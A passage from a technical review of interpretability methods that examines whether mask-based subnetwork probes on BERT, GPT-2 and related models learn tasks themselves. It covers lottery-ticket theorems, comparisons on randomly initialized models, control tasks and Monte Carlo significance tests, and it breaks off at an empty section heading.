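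Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, keeping its pretrained embeddings and using a masked random layer for the rest. This setup resembles Cao and colleagues' reset encoder, but with weight-level masks. The masked model reached 79% of trained RoBERTa's accuracy at recognizing duplicate questions and 91% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. These percentages overstate what the masks achieved, because guessing would already be right half the time on a balanced two-way task. Still, the masks built a good deal out of random layers.

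#### A theorem for attention

An attention layer needs a different proof because it multiplies pairs of words together. To decide how much one word should draw on another, each attention head turns the first word's vector x into a query and the second word's vector y into a key, then takes their inner product. If Q and K are the matrices that produce the query and key, the result before scaling is

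(Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y

Deleting entries from a random matrix can't turn it into an arbitrary matrix, since each entry either keeps its random value or becomes zero. A mask therefore can't imitate Q and K separately. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that only the product QᵀK affects the result. Each entry of this product is a sum with one term for every dimension of the query, so a mask can build the entry as a subset sum. The value and output matrices, which determine what information passes between the words, also appear as a product, so the same method works for them. Since attention already has the pairs of matrices the proof needs, the random network requires no extra attention layers.

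For vectors with d dimensions and an attention layer with H heads, the theorem requires each random head to have a query and key dimension n of at least

n ≥ Cd log(8Hα³d^(3/2)/ε)

Here ε is the maximum error, α is a bound on the size of the inputs, and C is a constant that the proof doesn't specify. The value dimension has a similar requirement. Neither requirement depends on the length of the text.

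Otsuka and colleagues extended the result to whole transformers, but only ones without normalization layers. This part of their theory doesn't cover BERT, which normalizes its vectors twice in every layer. They describe their proof as the first for attention and transformers. However, in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already argued, for an architecture with normalization, that pruning a larger random transformer can approximate any transformer. They used this to warn that interpreting a network by inspecting individual weight matrices can mislead, because networks that compute very different things could contain the same matrices.

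To test the attention theorem, Otsuka and colleagues trained small attention layers to estimate how fast a point was moving around a circle. They then imitated each one by pruning 100 random layers, using a solver to choose the masks. The average error was close to 0.8e^(−0.06n), where n is the number of hidden dimensions, so adding about 38 dimensions reduced it by a factor of ten. Longer inputs didn't make the error grow without limit. In a second test, on complete transformers, errors accumulated from block to block but still shrank exponentially as the hidden dimensions increased.

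They also searched for masks on random GPT-2 models with edge-popup, keeping 30% of the weights and training on Wikipedia text. The proof requires larger random weights in the query and key matrices than GPT-2 normally starts with, about 2.8 times as large for these models. Using these larger weights lowered the loss at all three model sizes, bringing it closer to that of trained models, and scaling the weights up further made the loss worse. A mask's score on a random transformer therefore depends partly on the scale of the random weights, which has nothing to do with the probe. This experiment is more relevant to probing than the one with circles because GPT-2 has normalization layers and gradient descent had to find the masks without a target to copy.

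### Removing whole neurons

Cao and colleagues' main results use neuron-level masks, and those are far less powerful on random weights. To see why, suppose the six hidden units from the first example also feed a second output. Their paths to it have these weights:

−0.35, 0.58, 0.07, 0.71, −0.66, 0.22

If the targets are 0.37 for the first output and 0.80 for the second, a weight-level mask can keep the last two units for the first output, giving 0.36, and the second and sixth units for the second output, giving 0.80. A mask that removes whole neurons has to keep the same units for both outputs, so keeping the last two gives the second output −0.44.

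The minimum number of random units grows with the number of outputs. Reaching any target between −1 and 1 to within 0.01 takes at least 7 random numbers, because covering that range requires at least 100 subsets. If 768 outputs have to share one subset, the minimum for a single input is about 5,100 units by the same argument.

Malach and colleagues make a more general argument about networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes

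g(x) = Σ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ contains the random weights going into hidden unit i and uᵢ is the weight coming out of it. Removing a neuron sets its uᵢ to zero. It has no effect on what the other neurons respond to, because their incoming weights stay the same. The mask is therefore choosing from a fixed menu of random features.

Masking whole neurons is closely related to an older method, the random features model, which keeps the incoming weights random and trains only the outgoing ones. Malach and colleagues prove that the two are equally powerful, up to a polynomial increase in width. A random features model can copy any neuron-level mask by setting the removed neurons' outgoing weights to zero. A mask can in turn approximate a random features model if the random network is wide enough to be treated as many copies of a smaller one. In each copy, the mask keeps a neuron only if its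 random outgoing weight is close to the value training would have given it. Averaged over enough copies, the remaining neurons behave like the trained model.

Neuron-level masks therefore share the known weaknesses of random features. Malach and colleagues cite a result by Yehudai and Shamir that random features can't approximate even a single ReLU neuron on normally distributed inputs unless the number of features or the size of their weights grows exponentially with the input dimension. Weight-level masks avoid this limitation because they can create new features by changing the incoming weights.

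The argument does not hold if the goal is only to fit a fixed set of training examples. In that case, a neuron-level mask can match any labels, provided the random network is wide enough. The required width grows polynomially with the number of examples, and it is larger when random neurons separate the examples poorly. On BERT, however, neuron-level masks have too few bits to fit random tags for all of Cao and colleagues' training words.

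The equivalence covers only networks with one hidden layer. Neuron-level masks could be stronger in deeper networks, where removing a neuron from one layer changes the input to the next and therefore the features available there. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) proves that masks on whole blocks of weights can succeed in random convolutional networks, but the required width is again polynomial.

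### Masks on a random BERT

BERT is too narrow for the theorems to guarantee much, even for weight-level masks. Each attention head has a query and key dimension of 64, but the construction for attention needs at least 768, because it assigns a separate group of these dimensions to each of the 768 input dimensions. With C set to 1, an error of 0.1 and the smallest inputs the theorem allows, the formula gives about 20,600. BERT's feed-forward layers have 3,072 hidden units for 768 inputs, or four per input, while Pensia and colleagues used 21 random numbers per weight.

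Those figures are for imitating an arbitrary layer of full width, though, and tagging parts of speech may require much less. With 21 hidden units per input, one of BERT's feed-forward layers could provide almost any weights for 146 of its inputs, or for about half as many if positive and negative values need separate groups of units. This rough estimate ignores normalization and assumes ReLU units, but it suggests that a weight-level mask could build useful circuits in a random BERT. The RoBERTa and GPT-2 experiments also suggest this. The theorems don't show that a narrower network must fail, because they only give widths that are sufficient for their constructions.

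Neuron-level masks are much more limited. Cao and colleagues' gates remove columns, and each column of the matrices Q and K holds the weights for one input dimension. Closing a gate sets a whole row or column of QᵀK to zero and leaves the other entries at their random values, so these gates can't form the subset sums used in Otsuka and colleagues' proof. The mask can remove some of a head's input dimensions, but it can't change how the head combines the rest.

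In the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, each column belongs to one hidden unit, so masking a whole column removes a neuron in Malach and colleagues' sense. The probe's trained head makes removing neurons less useful. If a linear head read the hidden units directly, it could give any unit a weight of zero, and the mask would add nothing. In BERT, further layers separate most hidden units from the head, so the mask can still help by changing what those layers receive.

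Even without a mask, a trained head on a random network is a random features model, which can be powerful. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas kept all intermediate layers random and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. According to Otsuka and colleagues, these models solved toy tasks with high accuracy as their hidden dimension increased. The subnetwork probe has less freedom on the input side because it doesn't train BERT's embeddings.

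Cao and colleagues' scores on the reset encoder fit this account. Their neuron-level masks scored barely higher than a linear probe on the embeddings at tagging, and far lower than fine-tuning at parsing. The penalty on keeping weights may also have lowered these scores. Zhou, Ramanujan, Shen and their colleagues found good masks in random networks without such a penalty.

Weight-level masks would probably score higher than neuron-level masks on a random BERT. Kumon and Yanaka used weight-level masks, and the share of weights they kept was within the range where Ramanujan and colleagues found the best subnetworks of random image networks. The low scores of neuron-level masks on random BERT are therefore weak evidence about masks like Kumon and Yanaka's.

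## Did later mask studies get low scores on random models too?

Often they did not. Three later studies trained masks on networks with random or scrambled weights, and in each one the masks could still do at least part of the task. None repeated the 2021 set-up, so they don't overturn the low scores that Cao and colleagues got on random models for parsing and named entities. But they show how much a mask's score depends on the task, the size of the gates, and which parts of the network stay trained.

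### Masks for one half of a rule

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a network that solves a compound task handles the task's parts separately. In their language tasks, the model must find which of four sentences breaks a rule. One rule requires both the subject and the verb to be singular. "The pilot near the trees are late" breaks it because the verb is plural, and "The pilots near the trees is late" breaks it because the subject is plural.

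They trained BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT, on such tasks until it was nearly perfect. They then froze it and used continuous sparsification to learn weight-level masks, one meant to detect only the subject's number and another only the verb's. The model picks the sentence whose vector is least similar to the other three, so there was no classification head to train, and only the mask was learned at this stage.

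They tested each mask in two ways. First, they ran the subnetwork alone. A subject subnetwork should find the odd sentence when the subject is wrong but not when the verb is wrong. Second, they inverted the mask, which removes the subnetwork and keeps the rest of the model. If the model handles subjects and verbs separately, removing the subject subnetwork should hurt its performance on subjects much more than on verbs.

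They knew that masks can work on untrained networks, so they repeated both tests on randomly initialized models. They did the same with ResNet-50, an image network, using pictures of shapes and rules about whether one shape is inside another, whether the shapes touch, and how many there are.

The masks could still find subnetworks in the random networks that computed one part of a rule but not the other. The table gives statistics for the difference between trained and random networks. Values beyond ±1.96 in the "subnetwork alone" column, or above 3.84 in the last column, are significant at the 5% level.

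| Network and rule | Part the mask targets | Subnetwork alone (z) | Subnetwork removed (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, inside and contact | Inside | −1.36 | 2.44 |
| | Contact | −1.73 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-50, inside and number | Inside | −1.92 | 29.20 |
| | Number | −1.41 | 48.95 |
| ResNet-50, contact and number | Contact | −0.51 | 57.47 |
| | Number | −0.26 | 0.54 |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Subject | 2.13 | 19.17 |
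| | Verb | 2.61 | 70.08 |
| BERT-Small, pronoun and antecedent | Pronoun | 2.46 | 122.64 |
| | Antecedent | 0.24 | 17.87 |

When the subnetworks ran alone, trained and random networks differed significantly in only three of ten comparisons, all on BERT-Small. The z values for those three are positive and labeled as coefficients for the random networks. If the label is correct, masks separated the two parts more cleanly on random BERT-Small than on the trained model.

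A subnetwork probe's score is that of the subnetwork alone, so this column matters most for probing. However, the statistic compares differences between two accuracies (on the part the mask targets and on the other part), so a random network could match a trained one on that difference while being less accurate overall.

In seven of ten comparisons, the removal test distinguished trained from random networks much better. Removing the subnetwork from a random ResNet-50 left accuracy at chance on both parts. In random BERT-Small, the remaining network often did well on the part it should have lost and badly on the other. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the subnetworks in random models play no causal role in their behavior, and that the main results reflect what the trained models learned.

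That conclusion is reasonable, but the removal test favored the trained networks in two ways. An untrained ResNet-50 presumably can't find the odd picture in the first place, so removing a subnetwork can't lower its accuracy much. The tuning also helped the trained networks. For each one, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting scores and masked layers and, among those that learned the task, kept the one with the best removal result on validation data. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of tuning them separately.

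The random subnetworks' high scores are unsurprising. A mask over all of BERT-Small's layers has 12.8 million bits, far more than the 19,000 needed to store the answers to all 9,500 training examples for subjects and verbs. Each answer takes 2 bits because it names the odd sentence out of four. The penalty on keeping weights was also weak, adding at most 0.13 to the loss on BERT-Small, compared with up to 1 at the lightest penalty Cao and colleagues used. The subject was always the second word of the sentence, so a subnetwork only had to recognize plural nouns from a small vocabulary.

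### A coarse mask on a scrambled network

Conmy and colleagues found that even a coarse mask, which switches whole components such as attention heads on or off, could partly fit a network with scrambled weights. They ran the experiment on a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward layers. Even with separate gates for the queries, keys and values of every head, such a mask has only 48 bits, too few to memorize much.

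The task was induction, which means continuing a sequence that has appeared before. If a text has already mentioned "Marguerite Oduya", the model should follow a later "Marguerite" with "Oduya". They used 40 passages of 300 tokens and trained the mask to match the full model's predictions at the repeated tokens. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

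They also dropped the classification head, which Cao and colleagues train alongside the mask. The adapted mask therefore has to produce vectors that work with the model's existing output layer, whereas in the original method the head could be trained to fit the vectors.

Conmy and colleagues made their reset network by permuting the head dimension of each layer's query, key and value matrices, along with the biases of any feed-forward layers, rather than by drawing new weights. This keeps the same parameter values and activations of about the same size, but the queries no longer line up with the keys they were trained to match. The embeddings are unchanged, so this is closer to the reset encoder than to reset all. They then trained the mask to make the scrambled network reproduce the original network's predictions.

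All the methods Conmy and colleagues tested fitted the trained network much better than the scrambled one. But subnetwork probing could also partly fit the scrambled network when closing a gate set a component's output to zero, and to a lesser extent when closing it substituted the component's output on an altered text. They take this as a sign that the method is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The version with zeros is closer to Cao and colleagues' probe.

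With so few gates, the mask probably didn't assemble an induction mechanism from scrambled parts, and it could reach a partial fit without one. Scrambled heads add noise to the predictions, so deleting the noisiest ones would bring the output closer to the original even if no remaining head did anything useful. The choice of target also matters, since the scrambled networks' scores changed little with the number of connections kept when Conmy and colleagues optimized task-specific measures instead of the KL divergence.

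They also checked whether masks on trained networks recover circuits that other researchers had mapped by hand. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Behavior of the trained model | Closed gates give zeros | Closed gates give outputs from altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.16 | 0.81 |
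| Identifying an indirect object | 0.49 | 0.82 |

When it used zeros, subnetwork probing did no better than guessing. This comparison somewhat favors altered text, because the researchers who mapped the circuits had mostly substituted activations too. Conmy and colleagues also caution that the hand-made maps are not fully reliable. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is certain, the ranking reversed. With a different loss, the version with zeros scored 0.83 and 0.80, and the version with altered text scored 0.53 and 0.19. Using zeros therefore does not always produce a misleading mask, but it's hard to predict when it will.

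### Trained embeddings on random layers

Chang and Bergen report the clearest results for randomized language models, using their weight-level masks for bigram prediction. As before, they score each mask by the correlation between the masked model's surprisals and bigram surprisals.

For the comparison with random models, they removed the penalty on keeping weights, so a mask could use any weights that helped. They tested one version of each model with all weights randomized and another that kept the trained embeddings and unembedding (the output layer that turns final vectors into token predictions). They also tested the trained embeddings and unembedding with every masked weight set to zero, and with a learned linear map in place of the layers.

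| What lies between input and output | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked trained layers, trained embeddings | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Masked random layers, random embeddings | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Masked random layers, trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Empty subnetwork, trained embeddings | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Linear map, trained embeddings | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

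When the whole model is random, the correlations are 0.09 to 0.23 lower than on the trained models. With the same mask, task and training method, keeping the trained embeddings and unembedding reduces the difference to at most 0.013, and on Pythia 160M the random layers give a slightly higher correlation than the trained ones.

Much of the score comes from masking the random layers. On Pythia 160M, the trained embeddings and unembedding reach only 0.305 with an empty subnetwork, and masking raises this to 0.965. The masks also score higher than the linear map on all three models, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the map because Chang and Bergen fitted it to the outputs of the trained model's bigram subnetwork, not directly to the bigram statistics.

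The fully random Pythia 1B also scored higher than the two smaller random models. Its mask selects from 805 million weights, compared with 85 million for each of the others. Lottery-ticket theory predicts an advantage for wider networks, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Random layers with trained embeddings resemble Cao and colleagues' reset encoder, with the trained unembedding in place of the trained head. On tagging, the subnetwork probe scored about six points lower on the reset encoder than on trained BERT. Chang and Bergen's masks lost almost no performance with random layers, perhaps because they could remove single weights and their training didn't penalize keeping weights.

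Chang and Bergen's target, bigram prediction, was also easy for random layers because it depends only on the current token, and the trained embeddings already contain a lot of information about each token. Parsing depends on how words relate to each other, and resetting the encoder lowered the subnetwork probe's parsing score by more than 30 points. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how well a weight-level mask would parse with random layers.

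#### Where the masks kept weights

Chang and Bergen's masks on Pythia 1B kept more weights in the first feed-forward layer than in any other layer, both before training and at every stage of it. Concentration in particular layers therefore may not be a sign of learned structure, even though Cao and colleagues' masks showed it on trained BERT and not on the reset encoder.

They suggest that this may come from combining the transformer architecture with the next-token loss, possibly because gradients are larger in early layers. If so, a mask can concentrate in one layer just because training changes its scores faster there. Cao and colleagues' map is safer from this problem because their random control came out even across layers. But other architectures and tasks need their own controls, and a concentrated mask by itself isn't evidence that the model learned anything in that layer.

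Chang and Bergen also tracked the masks through training. They estimate that a subnetwork with 500,000 weights in Pythia 1B could reach a correlation of 0.949 after 4,000 training steps, but only 0.919 after 143,000. By then, the full model was no longer making mainly bigram predictions, and they suggest that it may have partly reused the same weights for subtler predictions. The gap between trained and random models for a mask of fixed size can therefore shrink while the model keeps learning.

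They acknowledge in a footnote that mask training might be too strong a probe, and they defend their subnetworks mainly by showing what happens when they remove them. A trained model predicts text far worse without its bigram subnetwork, while removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the model has almost no effect. They also trained masks to preserve the full model's own predictions, and in Pythia 1B these masks kept 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights.

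This is good evidence that the trained model relies on those weights. It is less clear that the model uses them to make bigram predictions, since a mask could produce such predictions from weights that matter for other reasons. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes bigram predictions in its early layers.

### Comparing the set-ups

The four experiments differ in almost every choice that could affect a random model's score:

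| Study | What one gate covers | What stays trained in the random model | What the mask must produce | Result on the random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | A column of weights | Embeddings, or nothing | Tags, parses or names | Lower on every task |
| Lepori and colleagues | One weight | Nothing | One part of a rule | No significant difference in 7 of 10 comparisons |
| Conmy and colleagues | A component, such as an attention head | Everything except the permuted parts | The original model's predictions | Partial fit, mainly with zeros |
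| Chang and Bergen | One weight | Embeddings and unembedding, or nothing | Bigram predictions | Nearly equal with trained embeddings, lower without |

Random models came closest to trained ones in the two studies that masked individual weights. That fits the lottery-ticket results, but these studies also had easier targets and little or no penalty on keeping weights. None of the four studies varied only the gate size on a random model, so the effect of gate size is still a guess.

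The effect of trained embeddings is much better established, because Chang and Bergen changed only the embeddings and unembedding between their two random conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that different randomizations test different explanations. Besides a full reset, it suggests reinitializing a single block, randomly rotating a representation, or using a partly trained checkpoint. For bigram predictions, a full reset alone would suggest that training matters a good deal to the mask, but resetting only the layers shows that nearly all of this effect comes from the embeddings and unembedding.

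None of the three later studies compares its masks with an MLP probe, so none tests the 2021 claim that a mask learns less by itself than an MLP does. The closest later comparison is in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), which trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks with inputs a, b and c. One task needs the remainders of a and b after division by fixed numbers, and the other needs those of a and c. The model therefore has no reason to compute the remainder of c for the first task or of b for the second.

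They looked for all three remainders with a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a neuron-level mask. The mask had no trained head. They trained it to make a layer's outputs cluster by the value of the remainder, then classified new outputs by comparing them with a single example of each value. All three methods found the remainders that the task needed, but only the nonlinear probe also reliably found the irrelevant one, which suggests that the probe was computing that remainder itself.

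This supports the idea that a neuron-level mask learns less by itself than a nonlinear probe. The test used a trained model and a variable the model didn't need, which is a different control from random weights. The linear probe also passed the test, so the result gives no reason to prefer a mask to a linear probe.

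## Does a low score on a random model show that a probe has low capacity?

Cao and colleagues' subnetwork probe scored lower than MLP-1 on random BERT for parsing and named entities, and they take this as a sign that it is "less able to learn the task on its own". A probe that does well on a fully random model must have learned the task itself, because the model has learned nothing about grammar. But a low score doesn't show that a probe has low capacity, because a probe can do badly on a random model for reasons unrelated to how much it can learn.

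An MLP probe takes the model's output as its input. Random layers scramble that output, but different words still produce different vectors, and the probe's own weights train normally. A subnetwork probe learns a mask inside the layers, so the mask's effects have to pass through random matrices to reach the output, and the gradient that trains it has to pass back through them. A subnetwork probe might fail on a random model because the weights contain nothing useful to select, yet fit thousands of arbitrary labels on a trained model.

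If a probe scores very low on a random model because it has low capacity, it should also fail to learn random labels on a trained model. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran both tests on a probe that, like a mask, works through the model's own layers.

### A learned prefix as a probe

Li and colleagues probed GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers and 117 million parameters. To find the part of speech of "brand" in a sentence, they gave GPT-2 the sentence, a separator, the word "brand" and an end marker. They checked which of 48 new label symbols GPT-2 ranked highest as the next token. The symbols have random vectors that never change, so this probe has no trained classification head.

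The trained part is a prefix of 200 imaginary tokens in front of the text. Each one has a learned key and a learned value in every layer, and the real tokens can attend to it like any other token. Suppose an attention head would produce the vector z at some position without the prefix. With the prefix, it produces

(1 − s)z + sp

where s is the share of attention that goes to the imaginary tokens and p is a weighted average of their values. Both depend on the token doing the attending, so the prefix can add different vectors for different words. GPT-2's own weights stay frozen.

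Li and colleagues call this approach "model-free", but its prefix has about 3.7 million trained parameters, given 200 tokens, twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers. That is roughly ten times as many as the MLP probe they compared it with. Their other baseline was logistic regression, a linear probe.

They tested all three on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with every parameter randomly reset. Besides tagging, the tasks were labeling phrase types, labeling entity types, identifying semantic roles (who did what to whom) and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Each cell gives the accuracy on trained GPT-2, then on random GPT-2.

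| Task | Prefix | MLP | Logistic regression | Always the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 94.28 / 13.14 | 94.01 / 47.89 | 89.56 / 38.84 | 12.58 |
| Phrase types | 86.66 / 35.98 | 82.09 / 45.24 | 71.32 / 42.67 | 35.66 |
| Entity types | 93.81 / 15.91 | 88.43 / 35.87 | 87.81 / 29.81 | 15.91 |
| Semantic roles | 85.46 / 33.36 | 84.13 / 53.05 | 77.43 / 47.99 | 33.36 |
| Same reference | 90.54 / 78.33 | 87.05 / 78.33 | 81.21 / 78.33 | 78.33 |

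The prefix nearly meets the standard that Cao and colleagues set for an ideal probe. It has the highest score on trained GPT-2 in every row, and on random GPT-2 it scores at most 0.56 points above always predicting the most frequent label. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefix learns much less by itself than the other two probes.

### The same prefix on random labels

They then ran a control task, giving each distinct word a random tag.

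| Model | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Control-task selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| | Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prefix | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| | Logistic regression | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On trained GPT-2, the order reverses. The prefix memorized more random tags than either of the other probes, so it is the least selective of the three. Li and colleagues assigned these tags at random, so GPT-2 can't have encoded them. The prefix must have stored them, which takes capacity. Yet on random GPT-2, the same kind of prefix got only 7.66% of the random tags right, about one point better than always guessing the most frequent tag (6.58%). A probe can therefore have plenty of capacity and still score very low on a random model.

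The prefix also has the highest selectivity on random GPT-2, at 5.48, but this is uninformative because the prefix fails at both tasks. Always predicting the most frequent tag would score 12.58% on the real tags and 6.58% on the random ones, for a higher selectivity of 6.00.

Li and colleagues saw the conflict as a problem with control tasks. They argue that if a control score depended only on the probe, it should be the same on any model, but all three probes scored much lower on random GPT-2. They are right that the score also depends on the model. Hewitt and Liang had made a similar point, comparing probes to craftspeople whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise treats control accuracy as a baseline for how easily a probe can extract random patterns from a representation.

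Trained GPT-2 may have made it easier to distinguish words and steer the output, but the pairing of words with random tags could only have come from the prefix's training, so the claim that the prefix learns little by itself still fails.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a different objection to control tasks. In a control task, a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, unlike in real language. The best possible solution is a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the tag a word had in the training data and guesses the most frequent tag for new words. The task therefore measures only how well a probe memorizes words, and a probe that memorizes poorly might still be good at learning rules that combine words.

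Both tests are thus more informative when the score is high. A high score on random labels, or on a fully random model, shows that the probe can learn, while a low score may result from low capacity or from something else.

#### How often do the tests disagree?

For probes that sit on top of a model, the two tests tend to agree. Four comparisons between an MLP and a simpler probe come from Hewitt and Liang's results, and a fifth comes from those of Li and colleagues. Each table cell gives the trained-minus-random gap, then the control-task selectivity.

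| Task and model | Linear or bilinear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging, ELMo layer 1 | 0.9 / 26.0 | 0.2 / 4.5 |
| Tagging, ELMo layer 2 | 0.3 / 31.4 | −0.1 / 8.8 |
| Dependency links, ELMo layer 1 | 9.8 / 6.7 | 6.0 / −1.0 |
| Dependency links, ELMo layer 2 | 4.6 / 6.2 | 3.0 / 1.4 |
| Tagging, GPT-2 | 50.7 / 40.8 | 46.1 / 24.4 |

Both tests favor the simpler probe in every row except the prefix, which has a gap of 81.1 and a selectivity of 19.8. One exception is weak evidence for a general rule about probes that work inside the layers, but it is the exception we would expect from the argument about random weights.

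### Why did the prefix fail on random weights?

Li and colleagues argue that the prefix's low score on random GPT-2 does not mean it is simply a weaker probe. A weaker probe should do worse on both models, as logistic regression does compared with the MLP. The prefix did worst on random GPT-2 but best on trained GPT-2. They suggest that the prefix can steer a trained model because it is interlocked with the layers, but that in a random model "the noise hinders the learning of the task". They present this as a possible explanation that needs more study.

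The experiment doesn't show which kind of noise matters. The MLP and logistic regression receive the vector of the word they have to label. The prefix has to produce its answer at the end marker, so GPT-2 must carry the word's identity there. Trained attention heads can pick out one earlier word, while random heads probably spread their attention fairly evenly and blend the word with the rest of the sentence. The prefix then has to push the result toward the right label symbol without a trained output layer.

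Short training may also explain the prefix's low score on random GPT-2. Li and colleagues trained every probe for a single pass through the data, compared with up to about 40 passes in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. The prefix may have been learning, but too slowly to score well after one pass.

The MLP and logistic regression differ in input as well as capacity. The MLP uses a learned mixture of all twelve layers, while logistic regression uses only the last. Each layer of a random model mixes in more of the surrounding words, so the early layers should preserve a word's identity best. Access to those layers may therefore explain some of the MLP's nine-point lead on random GPT-2, and some of its 21-point lead in memorizing random tags on trained GPT-2.

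### What carries over to masks

One counterexample is enough to show that a low score on a random model doesn't establish that a probe has low capacity, so Cao and colleagues' scores can't establish it either. The evidence is mixed on whether random weights actually kept their masks from scoring higher.

On tagging, the masks clearly weren't blocked as the prefix was. They scored 87.53 with the encoder reset and 71.53 with everything reset, whereas always guessing "noun" would score about 17. The trained classification head probably explains much of the difference between the masks and the prefix, because it lets a mask probe use any information a linear probe can read from random vectors.

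Ramanujan and colleagues successfully trained masks on random networks for images, and Shen and colleagues did so for translation, so gradients can pass through random layers. However, both groups used a method that ignores the selection step when computing gradients, so every weight's score is updated at each training step. In Cao and colleagues' method, a gate that is fully open or closed on a given draw gets no gradient from the task loss.

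The named entity results with everything reset look more like the prefix's results, since the masks' F1 fell close to zero under a stronger penalty. If random weights or the penalty blocked training there, we can infer little about capacity from the main evidence that masks learn less than MLP-1. Repeating the run without a penalty and reporting the training loss would help show whether training was blocked.

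#### The nearest thing to a control task for a mask

Nobody appears to have published a mask probe's score on a random-label control task. The closest substitute is an experiment in the circuit probing paper by Lepori and colleagues, who trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² + b modulo 113. This task requires computing a² but not b².

Linear and nonlinear probes both decoded b² with 100% accuracy, while a neuron-level mask scored 54.9%. Chance for the mask was 50%. Two numbers share each square modulo 113 (4 and 109, for example), and the mask's nearest-neighbor classifier was given one number from each pair, so it could get half the numbers right by matching them to the examples it already had.

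This is quite close to a control task. Each number has a fixed label, and the model doesn't need to group 4 with 109, so a probe has to learn the grouping itself. The same method decoded a² with more than 90% accuracy, so the mask's failure to learn this grouping wasn't a general failure to train. Only the mask passed this test, whereas the linear probe also passed in the earlier experiment with irrelevant remainders.

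The result is still weak evidence about masks on BERT, because Lepori and colleagues' mask covered one block of a tiny model and had no trained head, which could have memorized. A search for a mask can also fail when the model does contain the computation. Lepori and colleagues found a circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small but not in GPT-2 Medium, and they warn that their method can't show that a model lacks a computation.

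A mask may memorize well on trained BERT, since *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that masked BERT models performed as well as fine-tuned ones, and fine-tuning has ample capacity to memorize. But this is conjecture until someone trains masks on random tags. Doing so on both trained and reset BERT, with MLP-1 trained on the same tags for comparison, would show whether masks behave like the prefix.

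### Testing a score against many random networks

Even where a random model is the right comparison, one random model isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study whose authors put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. To guard against similar mistakes with neural networks, the paper proposes a formal test:

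1. Choose a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, and measure it on the trained model.
2. Make B random versions of the model.
3. Train a new probe on each version in the same way and measure T again.
4. Count how many random versions score at least as high as the trained model, and call this number k.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

This is called a Monte Carlo p-value because it comes from random draws. If training had made no difference, the trained model would be one more draw from the same pool, equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 models. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1), so the p-value cannot be smaller than that.

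| Random models | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |

Cao and colleagues give one score for each reset version of BERT. On parsing, their probe scored 47 points higher on trained BERT than on BERT with everything reset. With only one reset model, the p-value is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and it would be the same if the gap were one point. A 47-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that judgment relies on a guess about how much scores vary between random models, which can't be estimated from one model.

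With 20 random models, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if none of them matches the trained model. If one does, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random models, up to four can match the trained model and the p-value will still be below 0.05. Testing several results at once requires more random models. Cao and colleagues compared trained BERT with two reset versions on three tasks, which makes six comparisons. A standard correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/6 for each, and that takes at least 119 random models per comparison.

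*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that tests on randomly initialized models take little compute because researchers don't have to retrain the language model. That is true for a linear probe, which trains quickly on stored vectors. Subnetwork probing takes more compute because the mask changes those vectors at every training step, so researchers have to run and train through the whole network again for each random model.

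#### Comparing two probes

This test compares one probe's score on the trained model with its scores on random ones. Testing the claim that masks learn less than MLP-1 requires comparing the two probes on the same random models. A simple way is to reset BERT several times, train both probes on each copy and count how often the mask scores lower. If neither probe had an advantage, each would be equally likely to score lower on any given copy, and the mask would score lower on all five of five copies with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. Five resets could therefore provide reasonable evidence that the mask scores lower on random models, but they wouldn't show why.

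#### What the test found for ordinary probes

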